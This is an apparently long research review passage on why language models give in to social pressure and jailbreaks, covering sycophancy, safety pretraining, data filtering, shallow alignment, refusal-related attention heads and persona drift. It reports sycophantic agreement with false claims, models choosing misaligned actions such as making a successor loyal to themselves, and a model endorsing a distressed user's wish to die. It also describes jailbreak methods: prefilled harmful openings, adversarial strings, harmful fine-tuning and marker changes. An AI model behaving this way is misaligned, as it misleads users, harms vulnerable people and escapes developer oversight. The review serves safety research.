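A model that gives the true answer a probability of 95% and the false one 5% has an S of 2.9. If an expert's claim lowers S by 3.5, the model switches to the false answer. Training could prevent this by raising the initial S or by reducing the claim's effect on it.

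Tuning mostly raised S before any pressure was applied. The median increase was 10.75, partly because tuned models give more extreme probabilities in general. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gain was still 1.1 standard deviations, while the change in how far pressure moved the models was too small to distinguish from zero. The tuned models favored the truth more strongly, but there was no clear sign that they had become less sensitive to what people told them. This resembles the many-shot result, in which safety training changed the starting point but left the rate of learning from examples about the same. The pattern would also make sense if base and tuned models respond to pressure through the same internal parts, such as shared attention heads.

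The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the tuned versions had been through each developer's whole post-training process, which usually combines several methods. De Marez and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that agreement with a user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. Training a model to win that approval can increase sycophancy. They also cite Hong and colleagues, who compared base and tuned models from three families and found no clear effect. Some parts of post-training probably increase sycophancy while others reduce it, and the net effect depends on what a developer rewards.

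### From false facts to harmful requests

Agreement about facts is only a partial proxy for compliance with harmful requests. In both cases, a social cue pushes a model away from the reply it initially prefers, but that preference has different sources. A base model has learned many facts from its corpus, and larger models tend to hold them more firmly. It has a much weaker preference for refusing a request for drug synthesis instructions, because it has not yet been trained to decline. If it answers such a request, social pressure may not be the reason.

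Post-training can also strengthen one starting preference and weaken the other. Instruction tuning made models more confident in true answers, which helped them resist pressure. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, preference training for helpfulness made models less inclined to refuse. Judging a training method's safety by its effect on factual sycophancy could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

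Social cues also work differently for factual questions than for requests for help. When De Marez and colleagues had the user claim to be a child, a student or a professor without endorsing an answer, fewer than 1% of the answers changed. That makes sense, because being a professor doesn't make a false answer more attractive. But who is asking can matter a great deal when the model is deciding whether to help. In the drug experiments, presenting the user as "your sister" led to much more compliance, even though the user endorsed nothing.

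The factual results best support a narrower claim, that models learn a tendency to follow other people's endorsements before post-training. It is still unclear whether they also learn to be lenient towards family or experts who ask for something harmful. One could measure how much a cue changes the probability of a compliant reply in a base model and in its tuned version. This would separate sensitivity to the cue from the habit of refusing, which only the tuned model has had much chance to learn.

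## Experiments that change the text a model learns from

If the vulnerability comes from the training text, developers should be able to reduce it by editing the corpus. Researchers have tried removing harmful documents, rewriting them, labelling them, and adding examples of good conduct. The models are again small, but the researchers chose how the corpora differed, so the results are easier to interpret than comparisons between existing corpora.

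In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried four changes to the training text on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They graded web documents for harm from 0 to 5, started with only the documents graded 0, and then added material in stages. To keep the facts in moderately harmful documents, they had a language model rewrite them with an explanation of the danger. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, and turned those dialogues into articles that teach a moral lesson. Finally, they scattered a warning tag through harmful documents so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text.

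Later studies tested fewer edits. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents related to biological weapons. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of good examples by adding documents about AI systems that behave well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short moral comments in an assistant's voice into about a tenth of its documents.

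| Change to the text | Parameters | Tokens | Safety result | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 38.8% of harmful requests answered | 42.8% average score |
| Only the safest documents | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 43.8% answered | 42.7% |
| Rewritten documents added | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 33.6% answered | 43.5% |
| Refusals added as well | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 25.1% answered | No separate figure |
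| Moral lessons added as well | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 20.0% answered | 42.9% |
| Warning tags added as well, with special decoding | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | About 8% answered | No loss reported |
| Text on biological threats removed | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Little dangerous knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of retraining | No loss observed |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | Loss of up to 4 points |
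| Moral comments added | 3 billion | 500 billion | Fewer successful jailbreaks | Small loss in some versions |

The studies measured different things, so ranking all the rows together makes no sense. After the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, all of Maini and colleagues' models declined nearly every harmful request. The differences between their percentages in the table appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on school mathematics problems and tested them again. The requests contained no persuasion, so the percentages measure how well refusal survives further training, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment with safety text.

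Maini and colleagues also tested the base models, before any post-training. The model trained on ordinary text continued harmful prompts 44% of the time, and the one trained on fully edited text did so 11% of the time, so changing the text alone made a large difference.

### Safer models that read more conversation

Removing harmful text did not help by itself. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point gap between two models could be chance, since Chang and colleagues found that single-model comparisons often rank two corpora in the wrong order. But *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports the same result. With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the team's four.

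The improvement came from adding text, much of it conversation. In one published example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching was rewritten as a conversation between a parent and a child. The refusals are all dialogues, and the researchers often replaced the speakers' labels with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. The models that kept refusing were therefore probably trained on more conversation than the others.

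This counts against the crudest version of the argument, in which human conversation itself makes models easy to exploit. It fits a version in which a model learns how to respond to requests from how people in the corpus respond to them. The researchers kept the next-token objective the same but increased how often a refusal followed a harmful request, so a model had to give refusals a higher probability to predict its corpus well. However, the speakers decline at the start of their turn, so the model gets little practice at abandoning an answer it has already begun.

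The rewritten documents lowered the rate of harmful answers by 10.2 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit the lessons with the largest gain. The researchers added each kind of text to a mixture that already contained the previous ones, so the effect of each one alone is unknown.

The average score over nine ability tests barely moved, but this is limited reassurance because two of the tests could hardly have shown a decline. Every version scored close to chance on both: between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, and between 18% and 21% on CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test where guessing would give 20%. Still, the versions also scored about the same as one another on the tests they were good at, such as a set of easy science questions.

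Over-refusal is harder to judge because two groups reached different conclusions. Maini and colleagues tried 300 harmless requests on controversial subjects and found no increase in refusals. When Minder and colleagues tested the released version of the model on other harmless prompts, it refused 33.2% of them, about twice the rate of their own models. They then applied their own post-training to its base model, which cut refusals to 17.3% but made attacks succeed more often, so some of the apparent robustness was probably a greater readiness to refuse.

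### Warning tags and the question of timing

The warning tags work with SafeBeam, a method for decoding (choosing tokens from the probabilities a model produces). Standard decoding draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. SafeBeam instead keeps several partial replies going at once. At each step, it discards the half of the candidates for which the model gives the warning tag the highest probability of coming next, then continues with the most likely of the rest.

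With SafeBeam, the rate of harmful answers after mathematics training fell to about 8%. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags during fine-tuning instead of pretraining, the rate was about 30%. The model apparently needs long exposure to the tags before it can predict them reliably.

SafeBeam is also a practical way to address the vulnerability that some attribute to the next-token objective, because it can drop a harmful reply halfway through. It doesn't change any social patterns the model has learned, and it requires extra computation for every reply, including harmless ones.

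Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining to introduce the edited text. They trained models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the total. Before that point, the models read only safe documents. A fourth model read only safe documents throughout. The best starting point depended on both the attack and the decoding method.

For plain harmful requests, the best starting point depended on the decoding method. With standard decoding, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest base and instruction-trained models, and starting at 20% was best after mathematics training. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best at every stage.

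Timing made no noticeable difference to how often optimised gibberish strings succeeded under standard decoding. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much more robust to these strings than those that started immediately or never. The best schedule for gibberish therefore differed from the best one for plain requests, even with the same decoding method.

Sam and colleagues suggest that safety text may help a model more once it has learned some language and general knowledge, while the tags work best when repeated as much as possible. They didn't test either explanation directly. Models that started on safety text earlier were also trained on more of it, but the results didn't consistently improve with the amount.

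Starting early did not measurably reduce ability. The model that started at once averaged 37.2%, and the one trained only on safe documents averaged 36.1%. On a trivia test, the safe-only model scored 6.0%, against 12.7% for the early starter. Removing harmful documents may have also removed facts needed for the test, though Maini and colleagues saw no comparable gap on the same test.

### Examples of good conduct

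Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI systems in their models' training corpus. They generated news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and other documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. These made up about 1% of the corpus. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

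The unedited base model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most writing about AI cut this to 31%, and adding the good examples, with nothing removed, cut it to 9%. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each of these test questions, so the model may have improved only on those questions. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on 1,503 held-back questions for which they wrote no documents. Adding documents about badly behaved AI had less effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the original questions and leaving it unchanged on the held-back ones.

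The difference remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on unedited text. Adding the examples only during the last tenth of base model training gave most of the benefit. The average over seven ability tests fell by at most four percentage points, a small loss, but larger than those Maini and colleagues found.

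The experiment is good evidence that text about how a kind of character behaves changes how a model behaves in that role. The argument about jailbreaks applies the same claim to text about humans, who defer to doctors and help their sisters. But nobody in these scenarios tried to persuade the model, so the results are only weak evidence about how well it would resist persuasion. A closer test would add stories to the training text in which people try to persuade assistants and the assistants politely decline.

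The comments that Minder and colleagues inserted come closer to this. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had a language model comment on documents based on those values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about half a percent to the corpus. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the model being trained wouldn't associate moral judgement only with harmful material. Each comment followed the same marker that would later open the assistant's turn in a chat.

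All the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than the unedited model and better than a model not trained on the harmful documents. One of the eight jailbreak tests used the kind of persuasive rewriting that Zeng and colleagues developed. But the headline result averages all eight tests, so it doesn't show whether persuasion became less effective.

The timing of the comments affected the models' values much more than their resistance to jailbreaks. Comments near the end of pretraining protected against jailbreaks at least as well as comments throughout. In moral dilemmas about AI, however, the 3-billion-parameter model with comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. The gap was only about four points between two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

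A developer who wants protection against jailbreaks could therefore add the comments late, without repeating most of pretraining. The result also suggests that refusing under attack and choosing well in a dilemma are separate abilities, so success at one shouldn't count as evidence of the other. The larger models showed a small loss of general ability with the late comments, though Minder and colleagues say this may be random variation.

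### How long the protection lasts

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and comments throughout pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept the rate at about 2% for every model. Changing the marker that opens the assistant's turn, without any retraining, also broke refusal in every model, and the models with comments were affected most.

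These results are hard to reconcile with those of Maini and colleagues, whose edited models kept refusing after mathematics training. The two groups used different text, post-training and further training, any of which could explain the disagreement. Perhaps Maini and colleagues' dialogues taught refusal itself, while Minder and colleagues' comments mostly taught judgement. But when Minder and colleagues included reasons for refusing in their comments, the small model became easier to jailbreak, which casts doubt on that explanation.

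Other researchers have tried to move the protection to models with ordinary pretraining. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used the released model from Maini and colleagues as a teacher. A student model writes a reply, and at every position the researchers compare its next-token probabilities with the teacher's. Training then reduces

sum over positions of KL(student's probabilities‖teacher's probabilities)

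where KL again measures how much the two differ. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the student gives 90% to a harmful one while the teacher gives it 5%. That position adds about 2.4 to the sum, so training pushes the student strongly towards the safer token.

The student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters. After mathematics training, it answered 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for a copy that had received only standard safety training. Their general ability scores were similar, at 48.2% for the student and 48.0% for the copy. Larger students from the Llama family also benefited, though less. The one with 8 billion parameters answered 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% after standard safety training.

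Two comparisons help explain why this worked. When the student learned from replies the teacher had written, its rate after mathematics training was 15.5%, no better than with standard safety training. When the student wrote its own replies but had a teacher with ordinary pretraining, the rate was 15.8%. So the teacher's pretraining mattered, and so did correcting the student partway through its own replies. This correction gives the student practice at abandoning a harmful answer it has begun, which the dialogues in the pretraining corpus rarely provide.

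The transferred protection was weaker than the original. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful examples, and once these made up 20%, the student did no better than a model with standard safety training, while the teacher was still much safer. Even so, a model trained on an ordinary corpus can evidently acquire much of this protection later.

Safety pretraining is unlikely to explain why Shang and colleagues' teacher scored below SmolLM2 on four tests, though they suggest that it may reduce general ability. Their teacher averaged 27.4%, but the model that Maini and colleagues trained on raw web text averages only 27.7% on the same tests, based on Maini and colleagues' published scores. SmolLM2 probably had better pretraining overall.

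### Removing what a model knows

Filtering worked much better for O'Brien and colleagues, who were trying to remove knowledge rather than willingness. They compiled a list of terms from documents about biological threats. Their strictest version deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. A less strict version sent suspect documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept many of the harmless ones.

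The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject, and training them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material restored only part of what they lacked. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but related ones presumably suffered, because the researchers chose to delete too much rather than too little. A virologist with a legitimate question would presumably get less help.

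Deleting these documents doesn't remove the social patterns from the training text. A filtered model could be as deferential to experts as any other, but an attacker who exploited that deference would gain little, because the model doesn't have the dangerous information. For the narrow purpose of withholding that information, a developer can avoid the trade-off between resisting manipulation and responding well to people.

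The method has two limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Many harmful requests also require no rare knowledge. For example, writing a fraudulent business email takes most of the same skills as writing an ordinary one.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

By contrast, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added offensive text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, which ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

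Training on more 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to steer them away from toxicity, some of the models trained on 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on none. With strong steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text grew, then rose again at higher shares. A moderate amount of 4chan text also slightly improved MMLU scores.

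Li and colleagues explain this through what they call entanglement. A model represents features such as toxicity as directions in its internal activity, and it has more features than independent directions, so some have to overlap. They define

entanglement of feature i = largest |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length one. At zero, pushing against toxicity affects nothing else. At 0.8, each unit of push moves some other feature by 0.8 units. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has read more toxic text can suppress it with less damage to everything else.

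In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to internal activity detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately when the training data included 4chan. The difference is modest but fits the explanation. Tice and colleagues saw a similar reversal. After post-training, their model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unedited text.

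This finding complicates any plan to protect models by deleting examples of manipulation. A model that has read about many confidence tricks may represent them clearly enough that a developer can train it to resist them without making it suspicious of everyone. This is only a possibility, because Li and colleagues measured toxic language, not manipulation.

### Text from drunk people

*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) tested whether a model that learned to write like people who have been drinking, who often reveal secrets and act recklessly, would also become less careful. The researchers collected about 64,000 messages, mostly from a Reddit forum about drinking, and fine-tuned models on most of them.

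After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B complied with 100 harmful requests 51% of the time, Llama 3 8B 63% and Mistral 7B 74%. *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, a university announcement (Mackey-Laws, 2026), reported that drunken text makes models more likely to leak secrets and answer harmful questions.

The study's control makes the role of drunkenness much less certain. The researchers fine-tuned the same three models on sober everyday dialogue with added typing errors, and those versions complied with 40%, 50% and 85% of requests. Average compliance was 63% after drunk text and 58% after sober text, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 requests per model. Shetty and colleagues conclude that surface style alone doesn't drive the harmful behaviour, but one of the three models was safer after drunk text than after sober text.

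Offensive content doesn't seem to be responsible either. When the researchers removed the toxic messages, about a fifth of the training set, compliance rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the other. A more likely explanation is that almost any fine-tuning without safety examples weakens refusal, as fine-tuning on mathematics did for Maini and colleagues and fine-tuning on chemistry did for Minder and colleagues. Everyday dialogue might also weaken it more than other text. Fine-tuning a third set of models on encyclopedia articles would help distinguish these explanations.

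Shetty and colleagues also told the models to act drunk, without fine-tuning them. Llama 3 8B then complied with 76% of the requests and Mistral 7B with 90%, both higher rates than after fine-tuning on drunk text. The models could evidently already imitate a drunk person. That fits the idea that they learned such characters in pretraining, but they had also been instruction-trained, so the result can't show which stage was responsible.

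Fine-tuning is only an analogue of changing a pretraining corpus, partly because the order is reversed. In pretraining, a model reads drunk messages along with everything else and learns to refuse later. Here, the models had already learned to refuse, and training on a small, uniform set of messages then made them refuse less. The messages also total only about two million words, while the pretraining experiments used as many as 600 billion tokens. A model that had met the same messages in pretraining might have learned to recognise drunk people without writing like them.

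### The comparison that is still missing

The most direct test would be to train matched models with and without conversational text and then try persuasion on both. None of these studies did that. Li and colleagues varied the amount of forum conversation, but the conversation was also abusive, and they measured toxicity. Chang and colleagues compared corpora with and without Reddit, but didn't isolate the effect of social cues. Minder and colleagues did test persuasive rewrites, but on models whose corpora differed in moral comments.

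The experiment looks feasible, because Maini and colleagues used a language model to turn web pages into dialogues, and a similar process could turn dialogues into plain exposition with the same facts. Deleting conversation instead would also remove many of the subjects that people talk about. Novels would need to be rewritten too.

Post-training poses a bigger difficulty because it consists largely of conversations. A model pretrained without any might still learn deference from a few hundred thousand examples of helpful replies, so researchers would need to test the base models as well. Repeating the runs for each corpus would also be expensive. For models the size of those Tice and colleagues used, each run takes about 20,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

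The researchers would look at the difference in compliance between persuasive and neutral prompts, since a model could comply less with both and still be just as susceptible to persuasion. If the difference shrank, they could then check whether the model had also become worse at using legitimate context.

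## Evidence from inside the models

Behavioural experiments can show that a cue makes a model comply, but not which part of the model is responsible. Researchers who have the model's parameters can look for that part and check whether it existed before post-training.

A model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The capital of France is", for example, a head might carry information about France to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads.

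An activation can accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. They can set an attention head's output to zero, scale it, or replace it with the same head's output from a different prompt, which is called patching. If patching one head turns an answer into a refusal, that head helps determine whether the model refuses.

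### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They used 330 harmful requests, each followed by a harmful answer, and measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token probabilities at every token of the answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

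It matters because of how probabilities multiply:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the reply | harmful opening)

Suppose safety training cuts the chance that a model begins a harmful reply from 50% to 0.1%, but leaves the chance that it continues one at 90%. The overall chance of a harmful reply falls from 45% to 0.09%, and the model looks very safe. But if an attacker gets the harmful opening in place some other way, the chance that the model continues is still 90%. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its reply already contained the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when it contained the first 40.

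The same tendency to continue a reply as it began also helps developers. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, although the model had received no safety training. It had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only has to make the model likely to start one. A developer who somehow removed the tendency to continue would lose this benefit too.

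Qi and colleagues think safety training changes only the opening of a reply because nothing in the training pushes the change further. People who write example answers don't naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to training signals that concentrate on early tokens and fade later in the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the model's tendency to continue text coherently. These explanations are compatible, because if a base model already continues a refusal safely, training has little error to correct in the later tokens.

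Shallow alignment also explains why fine-tuning undoes safety so quickly, and does so more specifically than elasticity. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated the attack with a penalty for changing the probabilities of early tokens, concentrated on the first five. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

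The researchers also trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. When the model's answer was made to start with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Gibberish strings still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. The model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%, so the training reduced answer quality only slightly on this measure. The training examples are incoherent as English, which may be why the web and human labelers supply few of them.

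"Shallow" describes a model's output better than its internal activations. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and read the activations there. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly those activations separated harmful content from harmless. Activations at the answer's own tokens separated the two much less clearly. This difference may partly explain why changing the marker broke refusal in the models that Minder and colleagues trained.

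The main measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but it cites the same work. Its method has the model assess a request and decide before answering. The trained model differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, but hardly at all after the decision. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep alignment "an open challenge".

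### Heads for refusing and heads for continuing

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the attention heads behind this conflict in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Their jailbreak exploits the models' tendency to continue text. It doesn't cite an expert, make a promise or mention a relative, so it tests the argument that the vulnerability comes from next-token prediction, not the argument that it comes from social habits learned from human conversation.

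They ran each model on a prompt that it refused and on a jailbreak version of the same request, then patched one head at a time. They scored each head by

KL(refusing run‖jailbreak run) − KL(refusing run‖patched run)

A high score is supposed to mean that the patch moved the model's predictions back towards refusal. This holds if the researchers copied activations from the refusing run into the jailbreak run. They describe copying them the other way, which would give the highest score to a head with no influence. This is probably an error in the description, since the heads they selected did turn out to matter.

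In Llama, most heads scored low, and the highest-scoring heads were in the middle and late layers. Deng and colleagues set the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. The table shows attack success rates for Llama on three collections of harmful requests when they changed three heads of the same kind at once. "Amplified" means that they multiplied the heads' output by five.

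| Requests | No change | Safety heads amplified | Safety heads at zero | Continuation heads amplified | Continuation heads at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 34.0% | 64.2% | 11.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 44.0% |

Zeroing three randomly chosen heads changed the rates by at most one point, so the selected heads have a real effect. Deng and colleagues conclude that the jailbreak arises from competition between the model's tendency to continue the text and the safety behavior it learned in training.

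Zeroing the heads had a smaller effect than amplifying them, but the zeroing results are more relevant to how the model normally behaves. With the three continuation heads zeroed, the attack kept 70% to 77% of its original success. Either many other components also support continuation, or much of the jailbreak's effect comes from something else. Amplification multiplied a head's output by five, which puts the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself, and the published tests did not amplify random heads for comparison.

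The names are also broader than the test supports. A "continuation head" is one whose removal makes this attack fail more often. To show that it serves continuation in general, the researchers would have to check whether removing it also makes the model worse at continuing a story or a list. Even "safety head" covers different jobs in different models. The researchers tested this by asking each model only whether a request was harmful. Zeroing Llama's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. Zeroing Qwen's changed nothing, while amplifying them fivefold cut recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. The researchers infer that these heads help Llama to recognise harm and help Qwen to carry out a refusal.

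They also stopped every reply after 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. That is enough to see whether a model starts to comply, but not whether it would have finished a usable answer or gone on to refuse. If safety training mostly affects the opening, a test this short covers only the part of the reply where safety training is strongest. Both models are old and have seven billion parameters, so a current commercial assistant may not have the same heads.

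Deng and colleagues turned their finding into a defence. At each token, they ran the model unchanged, then with the safety heads amplified, then with the continuation heads amplified, and combined the scores for each possible next token:

steered score = unchanged score + α × (safety score − continuation score)

where α sets the strength. On JailbreakBench, attack success fell from 26% to 11% for Llama and from 36% to 9% for Qwen. Llama's general ability barely changed. Its score on MMLU, the four-choice exam, rose from 47.1% to 48.1%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.6% to 29.8%. Qwen lost more, dropping from 74.1% to 71.8% on MMLU and from 72.5% to 61.6% on IFEval.

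Most of Qwen's 10.9-point loss on IFEval may come from steering disturbing the model's computation, as in the theory of steering by Wolf and colleagues. The loss may therefore not be good evidence for the fourth step, that removing the vulnerability damages useful behaviour. When the researchers steered with random heads, Qwen lost 7.4 points on the same test and became only slightly safer. When they trained a copy of Qwen to imitate the steered model without steering, the copy kept the safety and almost all of the ability, with attack success falling to 8% and IFEval recovering to 71.9%. However, they chose α using the same requests on which they reported the results, and they didn't test whether the steered models refused more harmless requests.

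### Opinion heads before and after tuning

Deng and colleagues didn't report any tests on base models, so it's unclear whether the continuation heads come from pretraining. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did include a base model for comparison in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, but they studied a different behaviour, factual sycophancy.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct four-choice science questions and kept those that it answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. They then patched activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one. Let the gap be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. The effect of a patch is

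recovery = (gap after patching − gap with opinion) / (gap without opinion − gap with opinion)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it completely undid the opinion's influence.

The user's opinion began to affect the model's processing of the end of the prompt at around layer 12, but the answer wasn't determined until layer 17. Between those layers, a small group of attention heads carried information about the opinion forward. Patching four of them cut agreement with the user from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. Setting a single head to zero reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most six percentage points, so a developer might be able to weaken the tendency to agree without much damage to factual knowledge.

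The heads responded to more than a repeated letter. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four were, and several of the heads that mattered only in this case seemed to suppress the model's original answer. These two ordinary ways of pressing someone to change their mind therefore work through partly different components, so susceptibility to people may not be one thing that a developer could find and remove.

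Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they could compare with the tuned version head by head because the two share an architecture. The two versions had seven of their ten strongest opinion heads in common, and nine of their ten strongest heads for retrieving an answer. Average recovery from the tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned model. For the answer-retrieval heads, it was 0.117 before tuning and 0.118 after.

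Pretraining seems to supply the mechanism, and post-training seems to strengthen the part that carries opinions without changing the part that retrieves answers. If post-training had created the tendency, the base model should have lacked these heads or had different ones. Meincke and colleagues guessed at much the same sequence for persuasion, and this finding is the most direct evidence for it so far.

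The doubling is less certain. The researchers picked the ten heads that were strongest after tuning, which tends to exaggerate the increase. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was about a third. Recovery is also measured as a share of the opinion's total effect in each model, so tuning might have concentrated the effect in fewer heads without making opinions more persuasive. That would fit better with the behavioural comparisons, in which tuned models usually gave in less often than base models.

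A base model also has no settled representation of a user, so Chen and colleagues gave both versions the wrong answer as a statement of fact, with no speaker. A model that follows that statement may be relying on the text in its prompt rather than deferring to a person. The comparison covers only one pair of models and only factual questions. The obvious next step would be to look for the attention heads that respond to "your sister" in a request for drug synthesis and check whether the base model has them too.

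### Drifting out of character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies the character a model plays. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of all the roles to the model's default character. Reviewers and consultants lie towards the assistant end, and bards, hermits and ghosts lie at the other.

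Part of this axis exists before post-training. When the researchers steered two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete "My job is to", they more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The assistant seems to be built partly from helpful people in the pretraining text, as Marks and colleagues also argue.

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant's character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, a distressed simulated user confided in Llama without trying to jailbreak it. Llama responded more and more like a devoted friend, and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

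The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. Drift therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on earlier turns. After one persona jailbreak, a run of ordinary practical questions brought Qwen back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused the next harmful question in half of the attempts.

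The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely by following each of 2,750 opening exchanges, set in various roles, with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between distance and harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

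The researchers' remedy, activation capping, steps in only when the model drifts too far:

new activation = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activation is at 7 along the axis, nothing changes. If it is at 2, the formula adds 3 to bring it up to 5. Ordinary steering pushes every reply by the same amount, even when the activation is already above τ.

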